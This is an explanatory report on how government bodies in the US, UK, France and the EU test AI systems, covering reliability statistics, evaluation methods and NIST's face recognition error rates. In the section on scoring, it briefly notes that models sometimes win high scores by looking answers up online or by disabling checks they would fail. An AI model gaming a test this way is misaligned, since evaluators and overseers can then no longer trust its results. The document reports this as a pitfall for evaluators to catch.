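# How governments evaluate the performance and reliability of AI systems

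## What public AI evaluators do and how they define performance and reliability

A public AI evaluator is a government body, or a laboratory working for one, that tests AI systems and reports the results to officials, regulators or the public. Most are new. Britain opened the first state institute for advanced AI safety in November 2023, and the evaluators' international network now has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Public evaluators mostly test large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps.

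Developers test their own models and publish scores. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains why the British government wanted its own tests. Most evaluation of the strongest models was happening inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The companies also had no common standard, so two developers' scores might differ because of the models or the tests. An outside evaluator can give every model the same tasks, without the developers' commercial pressures. Ministers also wanted evidence for policy and regulation.

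A university or a nonprofit could do much of that. The department's remaining reason is that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which is harder for others to obtain. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon is dangerous, the examiner has to know which advice would work, and states guard that knowledge closely.

### Four evaluators and their access to models

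In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. NIST's description of the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST does not list a power to compel access among the center's tasks.

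The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 to reflect a focus on security and crime (ADS Advance, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). A reorganisation in July 2026 moved it to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute cannot compel access.

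France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation office PEReN and the measurement laboratory LNE. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise lead it jointly. LNE (2025) lists support for regulation among INESIA's missions but does not mention INESIA having any power of its own over developers.

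The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission says enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026. It can now require access to such a model and fine a provider that refuses.

UK AISI relies on developers to give it access to new models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A month later, the House of Commons Business,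 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The government may already be addressing this gap. In October it tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

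An evaluator with access to a model may still have no say over what happens after a bad result. UK AISI is a science body that measures AI systems and reports its findings. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator, that it will not designate any system as "safe" and that release decisions are not its responsibility. A certifier attests that a product or a firm meets stated requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK Accreditation Service to do this for private firms that test AI, which would certify the firms but not the models they test. A regulator such as the AI Office can impose consequences, whereas UK AISI has to rely on persuasion. This sometimes works, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes developers using the institute's findings to strengthen their models. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points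 out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's own assessment differs from the public one.

### Capability, reliability, robustness and safeguards

An agent that books the right flight in seven attempts out of ten can book flights, but few travellers would trust it with their holiday. Evaluators therefore need separate terms for whether an agent can do a task and how consistently it does it.

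Capability is what a system can do under favourable test conditions. Reliability is how consistently it performs a task correctly across repeated attempts and expected conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's general framework for AI risk defines reliability in an international standard's words, as the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is how well performance holds up under errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attack. A safeguard is a measure against harmful requests, in either the model or the service around it. Safeguards can hide capability, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to provide detailed information about it.

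A little probability shows how far capability and reliability can come apart. Let each attempt at a task succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that every attempt succeeds is p^k. For the flight-booking agent, with p = 0.7:

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
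| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.8% |

Researchers call the middle column pass@k and the right-hand column pass^k. Someone worried about misuse may care most about pass@k, since an attacker who can check the output needs only one success. An airline that uses an agent to make bookings cares about pass^k. To get three in a row right 90% of the time, the agent would need to succeed on about 96.5% of single attempts.

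The table's figures of 97.3% for pass@3 and 34.3% for pass^3 assume that an agent has an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. A second agent could also score 70% by always succeeding on the same 70% of tasks and always failing on the rest. Its pass@3 and pass^3 would both be 70%, and its users could learn which tasks not to give it, whereas nobody can know in advance which tasks the first agent will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with a consistency score, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With enough runs, the first agent scores 0.16 and the second scores 1.

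The same difference appears in the US government's data. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of reasoning problems, on each of which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other had questions about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, a difference that the averages did not show.

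Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see how much reliability had improved. Their overall reliability measure combines consistency, robustness and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and close to zero on open-ended assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and they have not yet covered models released since mid-2026.

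### One evaluation, step by step

The same study is a good worked example of an evaluation because Rabanser and colleagues describe their settings in detail. The main guide to what evaluators should do at each step is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers tests that software scores without a human judging each answer. NIST has a longer draft on the subject, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both the guide and the draft are voluntary.

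Evaluators first decide what they want to know and write it down before running any tests. The question must be specific enough to test, such as whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions rather than whether it is "good at science." Rabanser and colleagues, for example, asked whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate.

Then they choose tasks, usually from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The study used 165 tasks involving web browsing and file handling, which make up the validation split of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It also used airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to a booking. Other researchers had already found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues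 kept the other 26. Wrong answer keys especially distort measures of reliability, because they make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Tasks also need to be hard enough, because a benchmark no longer separates strong models once they all score near the top.

Questions and answers from published benchmarks can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score higher than they would on unfamiliar tasks. This problem is called contamination. Evaluators usually address it with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep from developers. In summer 2026, NIST started a programme of this kind, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, with first tasks in quantum dots, genomics and video. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on unseen data and publishes the scores. NIST does not endorse any product, and it warns against expecting similar scores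 on new tasks. A drawback of held-out benchmarks is that outsiders cannot check the answer keys for errors.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. It can use a released model through the developer's paid service, or download the model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can run its trained parameters. For an unreleased model, it needs the developer's cooperation or the legal power to require access. The International Network warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance because one host has compressed it. Evaluators should therefore record the host and compare their early results with published scores.

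Evaluators configure the system by choosing its instructions, its tools, how much it reasons and whether its safeguards are on. Turning safeguards off reveals more about what the model can do, while leaving them on gives results closer to what an ordinary user would get. For a capability test, evaluators also use trial and error to find settings that bring out the model's abilities, a process they call elicitation. The International Network ranks tuning the instructions on the questions used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run.

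Rabanser and colleagues then ran every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied between runs, for reasons such as how a provider's servers group requests. In further runs they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. Their robustness score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rephrases the request gets 0.75. They counted robustness as one part of reliability and excluded deliberate attacks. Most models handled failing tools well, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions, which is odd, and worrying for any system that deals with the public.

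Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer. For free-text answers, evaluators often use a second language model to grade them against a written rubric, and they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. They should also read transcripts, because models sometimes get high scores by looking up the answers online or by disabling a check they would have failed.

Evaluators next estimate the uncertainty of the score. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 200 questions of the same kind. In the simplest method NIST describes, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. For these right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. Dividing that by √200 gives a standard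 error of about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

A confidence interval expresses the statistical uncertainty of this result as a range. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 63.6% to 76.4%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true value. Error bars of one standard error, which Rabanser and colleagues use, are about half as long and would contain it about 68% of the time. A reader who mistakes them for 95% intervals will see differences between models that the data do not support. This risk is greater with small benchmarks, because a score of 70% from a single run on 26 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points.

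Running the same questions repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on those particular questions. Generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions, remains uncertain as long as the evaluator has only a sample of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

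The report should state the purpose of the test, the model version, the host, the settings, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. The International Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, because nobody can later interpret or reproduce an average on its own.

Even a careful report on a model may be a poor guide to the product that contains it. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. A bank's chatbot may combine a model with the bank's own instructions, customer database and filters, any of which can fail even when the model works as tested. Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents has the same limit, because for each benchmark it used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They note that another scaffold could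 produce a quite different reliability profile.

NIST's ARIA programme tests finished AI systems in three ways, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised. In red-teaming, testers try to misuse the system. In field testing, people use it in realistic scenarios, where they may encounter effects that its developers did not anticipate.

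## NIST's face recognition tests

NIST was publishing error rates for face recognition software by 2010, more than a decade before governments began to test chatbots. It long called its testing programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), but has since split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests software that works out whether photographs show the same person. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) tests software that assesses other aspects of a face image, such as the person's age or the quality of the picture.

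According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a developer sends NIST a compiled program, which the agency can run but not read. NIST runs it on photographs that the developer never sees and publishes the error rates next to the developer's name. Participation is voluntary, and on the main tracks a developer may submit a new algorithm every four months. NIST keeps adding results to its tables. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to one of the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

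This is a strict held-out benchmark because the photographs stay at NIST. When CAISI assesses a language model, by contrast, it often has to send its questions to the developer's servers. Only NIST can check the photographs' labels, and NIST (2019) announced that it had corrected some labels in one image set.

### Two kinds of error and a threshold

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares a match. Developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, warns against reading these scores as probabilities of a match.

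In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs, such as a new picture of a traveller and the one in their passport. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold for a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. On a phone with face unlock, a false match unlocks it for a stranger, and a false non-match makes the owner try again.

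Suppose an evaluator runs an algorithm on 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 10 million pairs of different people. With invented numbers, the results at three thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | False non-matches | FNMR | False matches | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 2% | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

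Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 removes 99% of the false matches but quadruples the false non-matches. The algorithm is the same in every row. This is why Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who administers the tests, says nobody can state an algorithm's accuracy as a single percentage (Route Fifty, *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018).

To compare developers, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that all have the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates. In the March 2026 results, at a false match rate of one in a million, an algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of the pairs of border photographs showing the same person, which ranked it 112th.

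### Searching a database

One-to-many identification compares one photograph with a whole database, called a gallery. If the person is not in the gallery, every comparison is another chance of a false match.

Take an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of one million unrelated faces. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − 0.000001. If the comparisons are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The search therefore returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The expected number of false matches is exactly one, but some searches return several and others none. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the general formula as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N for a gallery of N people:

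| People in the gallery | FMR of 1 in 1 million | FMR of 1 in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

NIST defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match anyway. An operator can lower this rate by raising the match threshold, but the software will then miss more people who are in the gallery.

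Most search algorithms compare the photograph with each gallery entry in turn, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust each score based on the others, and some use an index to skip most of the comparisons. Some algorithms also keep their false positive rate constant as the gallery grows. The formula does not work for these algorithms, so NIST has to run the searches and count the errors.

The consequences also depend on how many of the people passing the camera are in the gallery. NIST contrasts aircraft boarding, where nearly everyone is in the gallery, with a stadium watchlist, where nearly no one is. Suppose ten of 50,000 spectators are on the watchlist. A system that misses 10% of the people on the watchlist and falsely flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its alerts will be correct.

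Police investigations have traditionally used no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for a person to review. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% by design.

In March 2025, an algorithm from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared webcam pictures with a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. That percentage covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. An investigator with a photograph of a stranger cannot know whether that person is in the gallery.

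### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured how error rates varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, pictures from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth, and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

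In public debate at the time, people often cited two studies that had found poor accuracy on Black women. Those studies tested software that guesses a person's gender from one picture, which is a different task from recognising someone.

The researchers tested each algorithm with the same threshold for everyone, because a system in use usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. Most academic studies had compared groups at the same false positive rate, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false positives.

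With the threshold fixed, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans generally had the lowest. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect these rates. False matches were two to five times as common for women as for men, and also more common for children and the elderly. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

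False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, rates were lowest for Black people and higher for Asian and American Indian people, although the researchers cautioned that differences in the time between photographs might explain this. In the lower-quality border photographs, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A claim that face recognition "works worse" for some group therefore means little unless it specifies the type of error and photograph.

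Some search algorithms, including one from Idemia, had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the think tank ITIF, emphasized results like these. It pointed out that NIST's tests include poor products because anyone may submit an algorithm, and argued that the best algorithms showed almost no difference between groups.

ITIF's argument is fairly strong for false negatives, because an algorithm that seldom misses anyone leaves little room for large differences in miss rates between groups. It is weaker for false positives. In its December 2025 explanation, NIST says the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than for others.

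The tests may have contributed to this. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that participating developers' main incentive was to reduce overall false negatives, and planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across demographic groups, and the ratio between them.

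### Results from 2025 and 2026

Overall accuracy has improved greatly. NIST found that 5% of searches failed to return the right person in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, after developers had switched to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to images. The August results showed that the gaps between companies had since narrowed (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). In September an unfamiliar American newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, quickly rose to the upper ranks of the search test (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). The following month NIST began requiring new entrants to the search test to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

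The top-ranked algorithms have changed, but differences in performance between demographic groups have persisted. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found them again in the September verification results. In December 2025, NIST published an explanation with figures for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics. At a single threshold, and with only well-controlled portraits, the algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. The second rate is more than 200 times the first.

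To test searches, NIST used a gallery of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST cites one false positive rate that was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and another that was about 19 times higher for West African women. With at least one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

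Most of the apparent difference between the factors of 200 and 19 came from the makeup of the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. Dividing each false positive rate by the size of its group, as NIST does to estimate the underlying false match rate, reduces the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19 to about 50.

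After NIST published the 2019 study, some readers asked why rates as small as 1 in 10,000 mattered. NIST answered that small rates add up when a search compares one face with many. In its example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will produce a false positive. Women therefore account for about 96% of the false positives, though they make up only a fifth of the gallery. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which protects that group but increases missed matches for everyone.

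Rankings in the FATE tests also depend on how the algorithm will be used. For age estimation, NIST reports the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true age. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the weight given to different ages, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. For example, a shop that sells alcohol needs an algorithm that is accurate for teenagers and people in their twenties, even if another is more accurate for pensioners.

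### How agencies, buyers and courts can use the results

Developers advertise good results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in NIST's search test and presented this as proof of its leadership in trusted biometrics. The ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group, says sellers often cite such scores when they market face recognition as reliable and safe.

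Government agencies are among the customers for face recognition. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* defends the technology partly by arguing that important US government programmes use the most accurate algorithms. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) says NIST's tests have helped to legitimise the use of face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Buyers can use NIST's tables to shortlist algorithms, starting with the error that would do the most harm in their setting. NIST has separate tables for automated uses, where false positives must be rare, and for investigations, where a person reviews the candidates.

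In legal disputes, a court can use NIST's results to learn how often an algorithm errs over many photographs, but not whether it was right about one defendant. To judge that, the court would need to know about the photograph, the gallery, the threshold and the person who reviewed the match. When the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, it cited thousands of false positive matches that the system had produced in the company's shops. NIST uses the case as its example of false positives in operation.

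### Cameras, operators and policies

Grother and colleagues at NIST did not study the work of human reviewers, images from the internet or video surveillance, or the effect of cameras. A camera may cut off the top of a tall person's head or underexpose dark skin before the algorithm receives the image. They urge system owners to "know their algorithm" by measuring its accuracy on their own images, with help from a testing laboratory if necessary.

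Critics think the omissions undermine the scores. Canmetin and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, object that NIST's pictures are too good, its galleries too small and its benchmark populations too unlike the public. They cite Robert Williams, a Black man whom police in Detroit wrongfully arrested in 2020 after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. They also cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches. EPIC, a privacy organisation, also objects that NIST does not regularly test software on the blurred, badly lit or turned-away faces that police work with.

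In its reply to the Oxford researchers, NIST concedes that it does not have images with every possible defect. But it says error rates can be high even without bad images, since false positives vary greatly between groups even in good portraits. Poor images may make that variation larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm, and NIST accepts that they increase false negatives. This is a good defence of the demographic results, but it gives a police force no reason to expect the published false negative rates when using images taken on a dark street.

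The London figure is harder to interpret. As with the stadium watchlist, a system with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts, because hardly anyone who passes the camera is on the list. Even so, most of the matches in those trials could not justify stopping someone.

The objection about gallery size also has some merit. NIST's mugshot galleries contain up to 12 million people, while some companies search hundreds of millions of faces. If an algorithm compares faces one by one, its expected number of false matches grows in proportion to the gallery. An algorithm that keeps its false positive rate constant may avoid this, but NIST's results for 12 million people do not prove that it will do so with 300 million.

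The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns against relying on human review, the usual remedy for all these errors. The software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult faces, so a reviewer may be unable to spot the mistake. The Federation recommends clear standards for how operators use the results.

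Policy also determines how much error is acceptable. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference between demographic groups for any biometric application. NIST's minimum for its search test is only a condition of entry, and legal accuracy requirements, such as those in the EU AI Act, are separate.

Some evaluators have tested systems in more realistic conditions. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition in live settings, and the Metropolitan Police uses its report as central evidence for deploying the technology across London. But Canmetin and colleagues point out that the test included too few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children, although the police have used live face recognition in places where it leads them to stop schoolchildren.

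## France's institute for AI evaluation and its testing laboratory

NIST designs its face recognition tests, keeps the photographs and runs the software. In France, several bodies share that kind of work through INESIA, a national institute that consists of an agreement between its four members to work together. Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality. This means it cannot sign contracts, own equipment or employ anyone, so its researchers and engineers come from its members. A member or a ministry would have to sign any agreement with a developer to let INESIA test an unreleased model.

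The four organisations had been preparing for more than a year when the institute opened in January 2025. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into computer systems. Inria leads the research and is supposed to draw in scientists from the rest of the country. PEReN, a technical unit at the economy ministry, advises on digital regulation. It already worked with Inria's Regalia project, which studies how platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers. LNE, the national measurement laboratory, has the longest record of testing AI. By early 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language software, image software and robots over more than 15 years.

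INESIA is supervised by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), which handles industrial policy at the economy ministry. It therefore answers to officials concerned with both security threats and the growth of French companies.

### A remit as wide as the AI Act

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer described the first as comparing systems and creating new benchmarks where necessary, for example in French. For the third, he promised metrics, methods and test protocols for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which include robustness, cybersecurity and transparency.

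He also said that this made INESIA very different from other countries' AI safety institutes. INESIA works within a law, and its remit covers the full range of systems that the law regulates, "not just generative or advanced systems". Articles 8 to 15 apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those whose use, for example in hiring or medical devices, triggers the Act's strictest product requirements. A small, technically unremarkable program that sorts job applications can be high-risk, though UK AISI would have little reason to examine it.

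The claim holds up if one compares INESIA with UK AISI or CAISI. It is weaker if one compares France with the United States, where NIST has tested face recognition for years and runs the ARIA programme for finished AI systems. The United States does this work outside CAISI, whereas France has put both kinds of testing under one name. That could help if, for example, LNE's experience with robots improved ANSSI's tests of AI agents.

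### How LNE tests robots and vehicles

LNE's head of AI evaluation explained in the institute's *Rapport d'activité 2021* why AI is harder to test than ordinary software. AI systems work in open environments, where nobody can list every situation in advance. They are black boxes, so a tester can only compare inputs with outputs. Some continue to learn after the test. Their behaviour can also be "non-convex", meaning roughly that good results in two situations do not guarantee good results in between. For example, a camera that detects pedestrians at noon and at midnight may miss them at dusk.

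LNE's answer was a set of facilities called LEIA, with a central store of test data and three test environments. LEIA 1 was to run purely digital simulations and LEIA 3 physical tests. LEIA 2, which LNE planned to finish in 2022, combines the two in a room nine metres square and seven metres high. The tester places a robot or a smart camera inside a cylindrical screen, six metres across and 4.2 metres high, and projectors surround it with a simulated scene. Software varies the light, weather and noise, and adds complications such as road traffic or people walking around a flat. When the robot moves, the software reads the motion of its wheels, tracks or legs and changes the scene to match, much as a flight simulator does.

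Simple statistics show why LNE wanted both simulation and physical tests. Suppose a delivery robot must cause an accident on no more than one trip in 1,000. If its true accident rate were exactly that, and trips were independent, it would complete n trips without an accident with probability 0.999^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 2,995. A tester would need about 3,000 accident-free trips to be 95% confident that the robot meets the requirement. For a limit of one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000. Nobody can run that many trips on a test track, while a computer can simulate them fairly cheaply. But simulated trips are evidence only about the conditions the software models, so they will not reveal that wet leaves on a sensor blind the robot if the software omits wet leaves.

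LNE faced this problem in Prissma, a project to create an approval scheme for AI in autonomous vehicles. It led three of the project's eight parts. In one, it wrote a general protocol for testing what a vehicle does. In another, it had to decide how much simulation the approval process should accept and how to certify the quality of simulated tests. In the third, it had to decide which track and bench tests to require. The partners planned to prepare the protocol in 2021, build the tools in 2022, run tests in 2023, and try the whole process on driverless shuttles and delivery robots in 2024.

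A test of this kind also needs a measure of danger, because counting collisions ignores near misses. In a related project, LNE developed formulas for scoring how dangerous a vehicle's decisions are, and planned to compare the scores with the judgements of a panel of people. If a formula based on the seconds left before a possible collision gives a tight overtaking manoeuvre a safe score, but most of the panel finds it alarming, the formula may omit a relevant factor. The panel could also be wrong, since people are not especially good at judging speed and distance. Agreement would therefore show that the formula matches human perception of danger, while accident data would be a better check on the danger itself.

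The facilities were cheap by the standards of AI research. The state gave LNE €390,000 for LEIA 2, nearly half of the investment the whole platform required, which puts the total at around €800,000.

### School exam questions as a benchmark

Inria announced in early 2025 that it would publish a leaderboard comparing the performance of language models on new French-language benchmarks. Its partners were LNE, the government's national AI coordination team, the national computing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. One benchmark would include questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

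This comes closer to measuring everyday performance than most of what INESIA has presented since. A French school or town hall choosing a model cannot assume that the best model in English is also the best in French. Translating an English benchmark only partly solves this, because translators introduce errors and the questions may still assume an American reader. Baccalauréat questions avoid these problems because they were written in French for French pupils.

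However, past papers are widely available online with model answers, so contamination is likely unless the organisers use unpublished questions. The exam is also meant for 18-year-olds, so much of it would probably be easy for the strongest models of 2026. It may be more useful for comparing the smaller models that a public body could run on its own computers.

### Money for research and a first roadmap

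In September 2026, Inria launched a larger, €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes it as part of France 2030, the state's investment plan. The programme could support INESIA's first mission, since it covers reliability and Inria leads the institute's research.

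The state's record of underspending on AI suggests some caution about the sum. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, examined the country's AI policy since 2018 in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The government had planned to spend €1.1 billion on AI between 2023 and 2025, a third less than it first announced, but had used only 35% of it by 30 June 2025. The auditors blamed the slow start of most schemes. They also found that the strategy's governance remained complex, despite some successful coordination, and that France had made significant progress on trustworthy AI.

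They were judging the whole strategy, and did their fieldwork between March and May 2025, when INESIA was a few weeks old and it was too early to assess its results. Still, the finding about governance is relevant to INESIA, which has four members and two supervisors. The institute might reduce the complexity by giving its members a common plan, or it might add another committee.

INESIA's work programme appeared as a first roadmap. Nicolas Roche heads SGDSN, one of the institute's two supervisors. He mentioned the roadmap to the National Assembly's defence committee on 25 March 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026). He presented it as a matter of national security, listing it among the strategies his secretariat had coordinated, alongside strategies on defence, space, cybersecurity and foreign information manipulation.

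### The tests presented in December 2026

INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described what the institute published that day as its first output, 22 months after its launch. Some members had produced joint work earlier. For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, ANSSI led an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems, with contributions from Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries co-signed the analysis, and ANSSI (2025) based an exercise on it in which AI and security specialists practised responding to an attack on an AI system.

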